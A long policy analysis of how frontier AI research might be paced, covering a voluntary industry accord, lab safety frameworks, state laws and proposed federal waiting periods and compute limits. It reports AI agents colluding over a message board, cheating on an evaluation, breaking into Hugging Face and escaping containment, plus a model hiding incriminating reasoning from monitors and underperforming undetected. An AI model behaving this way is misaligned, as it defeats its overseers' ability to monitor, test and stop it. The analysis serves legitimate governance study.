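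The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing". Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, points out that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers avoid such words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment that uses them. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Martin also finds the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

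The wording is somewhat firmer than this suggests. Near the end, the signatories write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. A company that never hired an auditor would clearly have broken its word but not the law, and because there is no deadline, it could say that it just hadn't hired one yet.

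Sacks welcomed the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Although the administration opposes approvals, it has held back models it thought dangerous. In June 2026 it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before they returned, according to Fortune (2026). In August it declined to publish its framework for evaluating new models, so outsiders cannot see what standard it applies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary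 rules".

### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics of pacing suspect that the companies calling for it want protection from competition. They see this as regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure in September helped set off the debate. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps rising at an extraordinary rate, the company cannot afford to let the industry's "effective oligopoly" end.

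The article in EconoTimes describes several ways a slowdown might benefit large AI companies. Expensive safety standards would burden small companies more than large ones, and limits on chip exports would hold back Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek. A voluntary slowdown might also head off harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would also let companies earn back what they had spent on existing models and give them a respectable excuse if progress stalled.

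These motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mixed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, makes almost the opposite accusation, that the companies call for rules in public while paying lobbyists to defeat them. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or block mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI has since backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. That answers some of Bores's complaint but not the charge of capture, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a new one.

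Coxon's resignation seems unlikely to be publicity for Anthropic, since Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. The practical way to address concerns about regulatory capture is to look at who would have to obey a rule. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would spare most small companies, though it would still protect the leaders from a challenger about to catch up.

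Some opponents of pacing worry more about concentrated power than about profits. Zuckerberg presents widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Sacks made the related argument in August 2025 that no single AI was pulling far ahead, because the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another (Fortune, 2025).

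Competition makes a single runaway winner less likely, but it does not prevent all the leading labs from accelerating together, and it makes each of them afraid to slow down. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, replying to critics who saw pacing as a threat to liberal government, argued that an uncoordinated intelligence explosion could itself concentrate power. Thezvi accepts that any group able to steer AI development is worrying, but thinks the alternative is worse. Zuckerberg's safeguard also depends on the public getting the best models, which companies now keep to themselves at first.

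## The view that each model must pass set tests before wider use

Before the White House accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each set capability levels that require stronger safeguards. Under their safety frameworks, a company may develop models as fast as it likes while its safeguards are good enough for what its models can do; otherwise it has to wait.

Suppose a company decides that any model able to break into well-defended computer networks needs constant monitoring and stronger security. That level of ability is a capability threshold. The company loses no time if the safeguards are ready when a model reaches the threshold, but if they need another three months of work, it delays the model's wider use by three months.

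People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept the same rule, since it restricts little if the dangerous abilities never appear. It also partly answers the objection that a slowdown would delay new medicines, because only models whose abilities exceed what their safeguards can handle have to wait. But a company has to be able to tell when a model has reached the threshold, and the rule protects people only from the activity it stops. Holding back a release prevents customers from misusing a model, but the company may still be using it to help train its successor.

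### Three thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) sets a threshold with two triggers, either of which is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

The second is a doubling of the rate of progress. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to extra staff or chips, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress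 into one, for an 81-fold gain.

In the July version, Anthropic also clarified that the second trigger does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. This makes sense for detecting an intelligence explosion, because AI might only be making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. But it means that AI could take over much of the research without meeting the trigger. Anthropic's separate threshold for models that could sabotage the training or safety testing of their successors covers some of this gap.

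Crossing the research threshold does not automatically stop anything. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment, work on much stronger security, and publish the results with outside review. It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when all its competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions are worse than theirs. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

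OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and has said it would halt development until it had defined adequate safeguards.

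Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation threshold when it could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google then wants much better protection against theft and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the proposed use.

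| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI could replace the whole research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles because of AI | High: a skilled assistant for every researcher. Critical: a superhuman researcher, or progress five times as fast for months | AI substantially speeds up progress, or could replace any capabilities team at similar cost |
| What must follow | Logging, alignment assessments, security research, a public risk report | High: stronger security. Critical: safeguards that OpenAI has yet to define | A safety case and stronger security |
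| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body that Google does not name |
| What waits | Nothing automatically; development and deployment in two cases that depend on competitors | High: deployment. Critical: development as well | Release and high-risk internal use |

Google does not require a safety case for further development, but the security requirement still applies. Google can meet that requirement by judging its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

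If AI tripled the pace of progress, a company might cross Anthropic's and Google's thresholds but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold speedup. OpenAI has the strictest consequence, a halt to development, but it also requires the largest speedup to trigger it.

### Why internal use needs its own check

Staged deployment gives a model more users, tools or autonomy in steps, with a check before each step. A company might first run a new model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, then let a few researchers use it, and later let it work as an agent on company systems. Outside testers would come next, then selected customers, then everyone. A small group is easier to watch, and the company can withdraw access before a fault does much damage.

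OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers, accepting that this would also stop some businesses and public agencies from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The restriction on hacking probably did more for safety than the staged release, because a few days is little time to learn from the first customers.

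These steps are mainly a defence against misuse, which requires a user with bad intentions. A misaligned model could cause harm without such a user if it had the means, and it may have more means inside the company than outside. Staff may give it access to source code, research computers and the data for the next model, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face. Google's framework requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, but it requires safeguards against misalignment before high-risk internal use as well.

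Anthropic handles internal models partly by reporting on them after they are in use. Once it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model can stay in use during that time. In the accelerating example used earlier, 30 days is almost half the time the fourth doubling takes.

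OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, describes a stricter rule for the company's most capable models, under which an alignment evaluation can block a model from internal use. Someone worried about recursive self-improvement would want this kind of check because it comes before the model starts helping with research. However, it still comes after at least some of the training, and OpenAI had already learned that a model could do serious damage before it was deployed.

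### The Hugging Face incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of how well several OpenAI models could hack. The models obtained passwords, other credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traced most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release. A check before public release, however strict, would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

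OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the models' behaviour, two of them METR staff and the third on contract from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents were involved, but the investigators found that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. The 1,200 or so agents on the message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

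The investigation had limits, however. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary published the next day, notes that OpenAI defined the period in question as 7 to 13 July. By OpenAI's timeline, agents had been leaving messages for one another since 12 May and were still breaking into its systems on 19 July.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some that had reached the internet looked for answers on other companies' systems. OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is impossible.

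Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, which complicates the conditional approach. To learn whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold, a company has to let it try to hack. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to see what the models could do. When it later ran a similar test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, attempts to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Companies therefore need good containment before they test a model, when they know least about what it can do.

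OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs by having other models read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes as it works, but it did not monitor the tests in question this way. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

People also missed warnings. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related system failure on 5 July did not understand what was happening. They fixed the immediate faults and let the tests resume. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI could have avoided these failures without a better threshold, by watching its tests as closely as its products and making sure that staff who saw something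 strange could get a run stopped.

### Whether OpenAI had crossed its own line

Some outsiders thought the break-in showed OpenAI had already reached a level at which its rules required more. Its newest released model, GPT-5.6, had a High rating for hacking. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition of Critical might require a more severe attack, such as one that took control of a computer's operating system.

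The definition allows both readings. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. The agents had found unknown flaws and acted without direction, but it was up to OpenAI to judge whether Hugging Face was well protected and whether one break-in shows an ability to attack many systems.

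The company was quicker to apply the label to its next model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. A cautious version of this approach should work this way, because a model may have been in use for weeks by the time the company is certain.

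### The pauses of August and September 2026

Right after the break-in, OpenAI had already halted the use of frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold while the company gathered evidence from smaller ones.

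During the pause, OpenAI kept smaller experiments going and gave safety research first access to the more secure environments. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tool use by models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, even when nothing goes wrong.

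OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model for hacking and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first said it could not rule out that level.

Some of the published evidence was encouraging. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking requests that testers had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

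But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected. OpenAI notes that these results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring. They still weaken the case for release, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety when a model is better at hiding bad behaviour.

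The new containment soon failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a second escape, by an internal research model, occurred on 20 September and that the kill switch did not work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI halted training again because its improvements after the July break-in were not enough. OpenAI had restarted its large run only 23 days earlier.

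The two pauses support Sacks's point that a company can slow down alone, but they are weaker evidence that a threshold can make it do so. OpenAI began the first pause after a public and embarrassing break-in, and the second after another escape. The Astra rating added restrictions, but OpenAI applied it when it was already under great pressure to be careful. Nobody knows whether the same rating would have delayed a model without that pressure.

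In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI went further than its framework had required. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually meet the standard of a safety case, but admits that nobody can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it had separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that it was also monitoring every internal use in which a model had tools. OpenAI had moved its checks from the end of development towards the beginning, where the July break-in had shown they were missing.

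### Models that stay inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

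Axios does not say how many employees hold these views, so readers cannot tell from its report how common they are. The report is consistent with what OpenAI had published about its own escapes. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about this if the problem is control. Withholding a model removes most of the danger that criminals will use it to build weapons or attack hospitals, provided nobody steals it, but it doesn't remove the danger from a model that the company's own staff cannot control.

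Keeping such a model inside the company still has some advantages. A few hundred researchers are easier to monitor than millions of customers, and a company can shut down its own computers more easily than it can withdraw a product that businesses depend on. It might also use the model for safety research. But these advantages support only narrow, closely monitored use, and companies have a commercial incentive to use the model more broadly and with less monitoring. A company that cannot sell its best model can still recover some of the cost by using it to build the next one. Outsiders would then know less about the models that most affect the pace of AI research.

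A company could address this by also reviewing internal use whenever a model fails a release test. If the model failed because it resisted control, the company would restrict what the model could do internally until the fault was fixed. If it failed only because it knew too much about viruses, internal use could continue with ordinary security. None of the three frameworks has quite this rule, although Google's check on high-risk internal deployment comes close.

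### Companies that grade themselves

The most common objection to the conditional approach is that each company writes the test, marks it and can change the pass mark. Anthropic is one of the critics' strongest examples. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, turning the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry that it would not promise to follow alone.

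Anthropic gave up the promise because, it argued, a careful company that stopped alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace. It also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before rivals had tested it. The argument may still be correct, but people who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic would keep it only as long as it thought that wise.

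The threshold for AI research has changed even more often. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and revised it in February, April and July 2026. One of the 2025 levels was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, while the first trigger today is the ability to replace the entire research staff. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the major rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older threshold. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

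Anthropic's change is more fairly described as raising one threshold and adding other duties than as moving the line just as its models approached it. The company had already promised sabotage risk reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold, and the new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. Some changes were also unavoidable. Nobody in 2023 knew how research with thousands of AI agents would work, and a company that could never revise its rules would be stuck with its early mistakes. OpenAI's revisions after July made its rules stricter.

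The suspicion would be weaker if companies could not change a threshold while a model had yet to pass it. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and Anthropic publishes a list of the changes. Outsiders can therefore see that a rule has changed, but the company can still apply the new rule to a model it has already trained.

Outside assessors could help grade the tests, but they have the smallest role in assessing self-improvement, where they might matter most. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, points out that OpenAI's published safety report for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model beyond the company's research threshold and the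 public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreement, but they cannot block anything.

The METR investigation had limited access and three people working for six days, yet it changed the public's understanding of how many agents had taken part. But the investigators came by invitation, after the damage was done. An assessor permanently based at the company might have heard about the message board in May.

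OpenAI gave its own model its most serious rating, delayed parts of its development and published results that made the model look harder to monitor. A company interested only in sales would have done none of this, so the record does not support the most cynical version of the objection. Honest error is more worrying, because OpenAI believed in July that its test environment was secure and in August that its improvements were good enough, and it was wrong both times. Outside assessors might have made the same mistakes, but they would not have had a delayed product to consider.

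Anthropic thinks that third parties should eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI has moved toward a similar position. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the company wants all developers to accept common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not proposed an exact threshold or explained how a company would pass the check.

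## The view that law should set the pace of AI research

OpenAI wants developers to accept common limits but has not said who would enforce them. Its proposal includes no waiting period and gives the government no role, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a technology newsletter. People who want the law to set the pace think such limits will last only if every frontier company in the country has to obey them.

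Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and decides to wait 90 days before using each new model for research. If it waits alone, it may lose its lead with the first model. If the law makes both companies wait, the leader stays ahead and both have 90 more days to look for faults in each one. A two-month lead is realistic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as writing that frontier companies in the United States "are rarely more than a few months apart".

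People also disagree about who has the right to decide. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's own company was winning the race. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to move resources on the scale that pacing might require. A government could still choose a bad pace, but voters can replace it, which they cannot do with a company's chief executive.

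### What state law already requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every two hours in 2025.

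Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

None of these requirements limits how fast a company may go. The California and New York frameworks must cover models in internal use, but IFP finds that neither law requires a company to disclose anything specific about automated AI research. It adds that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had escaped and hacked other companies.

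Two bills in Congress would close part of this gap by giving the government more information about the pace of AI research, though neither would give it a way to change that pace. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. Developers would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially speed up AI research.

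### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency, and proposed treating frontier models like aircraft, with compulsory tests and an authority that could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* similarly proposed that the government be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. By the end of November Amodei wanted the government to have power over training too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. These would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

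Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents, but could share sensitive details only with regulators or independent evaluators. Most existing rules apply at a later stage, although thieves can steal an unreleased model as easily as a released one.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological, cyber and national security risks and for loss of control. If a model failed, the government could block its release or stop the company from training it further. Before a model is finished, the agency would have to rely on tests of earlier versions or of the model partway through training. The power to stop training is the biggest change from June. An agency that could only block releases would have had no power over the research model behind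 most of the Hugging Face break-in.

Evaluators embedded in each company would check that its safety practices worked as described, much as bank examiners do. The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

The last principle, pacing the frontier, is the broadest. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". An agency could therefore stop a model that had become much more capable even if it posed no imminent danger. Parekh thinks this principle and the testing requirement together come close to "a license to train" and received too little attention.

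In September Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a compute limit slows careful and careless companies equally. But compute is much easier to measure, because an inspector can count chips and hours. It can be hard to agree on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as the arguments over OpenAI's Critical rating in July showed.

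Amodei would not let companies use compliance as a defence against lawsuits. He also wants Congress to set "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could usually pass stricter rules of their own (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A weak federal law that overrode the states could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, because Illinois's audits might disappear.

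### How a legal waiting period would work

A waiting period would set a minimum time for each round of recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a new model, a company could not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying this would "prevent it from accelerating out of control".

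The ban covers only capabilities research. The company could still use the new model to improve security, look for dangerous behaviour or develop better monitoring. Its staff could also continue capabilities research with older models, so the wait would slow progress without stopping it.

The accelerating lab from the earlier example shows why the length of the wait matters. Its software doubled after 180 days, then after another 127, 90, 64 and 45. Assume that each doubling comes from a new model, and that all capabilities research stops during the wait. The second assumption is unrealistic, so the figures are upper limits.

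| Wait after each model | Length of the fifth doubling, including the wait | Time to complete five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 days | 506 days |
| 14 days | 59 days | 576 days |
| 60 days | 105 days | 806 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 956 days |
| 9 months | 315 days | 1,856 days |

A 90-day wait makes the first doubling 50% longer and the fifth three times as long, so it has the most effect when research is fastest.

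The rule would need to define carefully when a model is "significantly" more capable. A company could avoid the wait by making several small improvements that each fell below that threshold. The rule would also need to define when training ends, since developers now keep refining a model long after pretraining.

The exemption for safety work is useful but hard to police. Suppose a company uses its new model to look for security flaws in the code that trains its AI. The model finds some, along with a mistake that has been wasting a tenth of the company's chips. Fixing it speeds up the next training run, though nobody set out to do capabilities research. A company that wanted to cheat could make this happen regularly. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its own, longer limit, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated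 or too easy to get around.

A waiting period also achieves little unless somebody uses the time. It does not require a company to test anything, so it depends on the other principles to require testing.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

Amodei announced several voluntary steps in the same essay and described them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Parekh. Under the best known step, Anthropic's capabilities researchers have to wait 14 days before using a model in their work if it pushes the frontier forward, though safety and security staff can start immediately. The announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its policy did not require a wait at that point, so the 14-day wait goes beyond what it had promised.

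Two weeks is still far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters sees the difference as a sign of pressure on AI companies to keep up with their rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude almost indescribably inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. The six waits would then total 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's proposal for the law. OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another for 68 days when its monitoring raised an alert in July, so a fault can easily go unnoticed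 for longer than two weeks.

Anthropic's other steps may slow it down more. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, many of them found by its own models.

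The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the systems that detect and block harmful requests. The pause does not slow research inside Anthropic. If the company keeps training models for its own use, the pause will widen the gap between the models its staff can use and those available to everyone else.

Amodei presents the six-week delay as a serious sacrifice, and it may be one. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not seem worried. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives some support to the view that companies could afford to do more on their own.

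The advantage of a law is that it can bind Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had attributed the latest advance in its Gemini models to self-improvement. Nothing obliges Google to wait even 14 days, and Anthropic can end its own experiment at any time.

### Stopping, or limiting the compute for research

Amodei's essay gives principles rather than the text of a law. The AI Futures Project published more detailed options in August 2026, after working on them for less than a week, and called them tentative. The project would begin with the simplest option and move towards rules that are better but harder to administer.

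The simplest option is a temporary ban on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could require companies to use their compute only to serve outside customers and to leave any remainder idle. Auditors would have little to interpret, because any training run would break the rule. The group thinks the government could impose the ban almost immediately, but sees it as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

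Companies could still prepare for the end of the ban. They might generate large amounts of training data, then train on it as soon as the ban ended. Their human researchers could also keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, which would give them more AI labour later.

The next option lets some research continue. For example, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute would, bringing the effective total to about 10%.

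A company with 100,000 chips might have used half of them for capabilities research before the rule. Under the rule, it would use 70,000 to serve customers, 25,000 for safety research and 5,000 for capabilities research. With the spillover, it would progress as if it had 10,000 chips for capabilities research, a fifth of the earlier 50,000. If progress is proportional to the compute used, it would fall to a fifth of its earlier rate. Diminishing returns would make the fall smaller. At λ = 0.5 in the growth equation, with compute as the research input, progress would fall to about 45% of its earlier rate.

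A percentage cap also does not stop research compute from growing. If the company expanded to 500,000 chips, 10% of them would give it as much research compute as it had before the rule. The group therefore wants the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares.

The 70% minimum is easy to get around if auditors look only at who is paying. An AI company could sell compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. The chips would appear to be serving a customer while helping to train the company's next model. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and auditors with extensive internal access would check the records. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

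The 25% minimum requires a way to tell safety research from capabilities research. The group's solution, inspired by Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, is to make companies publish the code and results from this compute, with some exceptions. A company that used the compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with every competitor. An auditor would then mainly need to check that the company had published its work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

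Publication might, however, lead companies to keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and safety research on outdated systems may be less useful. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the minimum once the exceptions worked.

A company could also try to hide its progress, since the government would tighten the shares if models improved too quickly. It might train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. Auditors could give the model extra training on those tasks to reveal its real ability, and use AI to search the company's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

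### An age limit on the models that do research

As an alternative to compute minimums, the AI Futures Project proposes an age limit on the AI used for AI research. Companies could use a model for this research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. They could still build new models as fast as they liked and sell them immediately.

Under the nine-month rule, a company in December 2026 could use only models that had finished training by early March. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development in February and later led 26%, so the rule might undo most of that increase. Some of the increase probably came from better tools and working habits, which the company could keep.

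The group expects this rule to allow faster progress than compute minimums at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. It would also delay the point at which a model good enough to sabotage research, or pass its goals to a successor, could take part in the work. Companies now let their own researchers use a model before they sell it. Under this rule, a company could sell a model before its researchers were allowed to use it, which would give outsiders time to find faults that the company had missed.

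Sceptics should find the age limit relatively easy to accept. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up research much should expect the limit to have little effect on companies, because it restricts them heavily only if new models are much better researchers than old ones. If they are, the sceptic was wrong about the danger.

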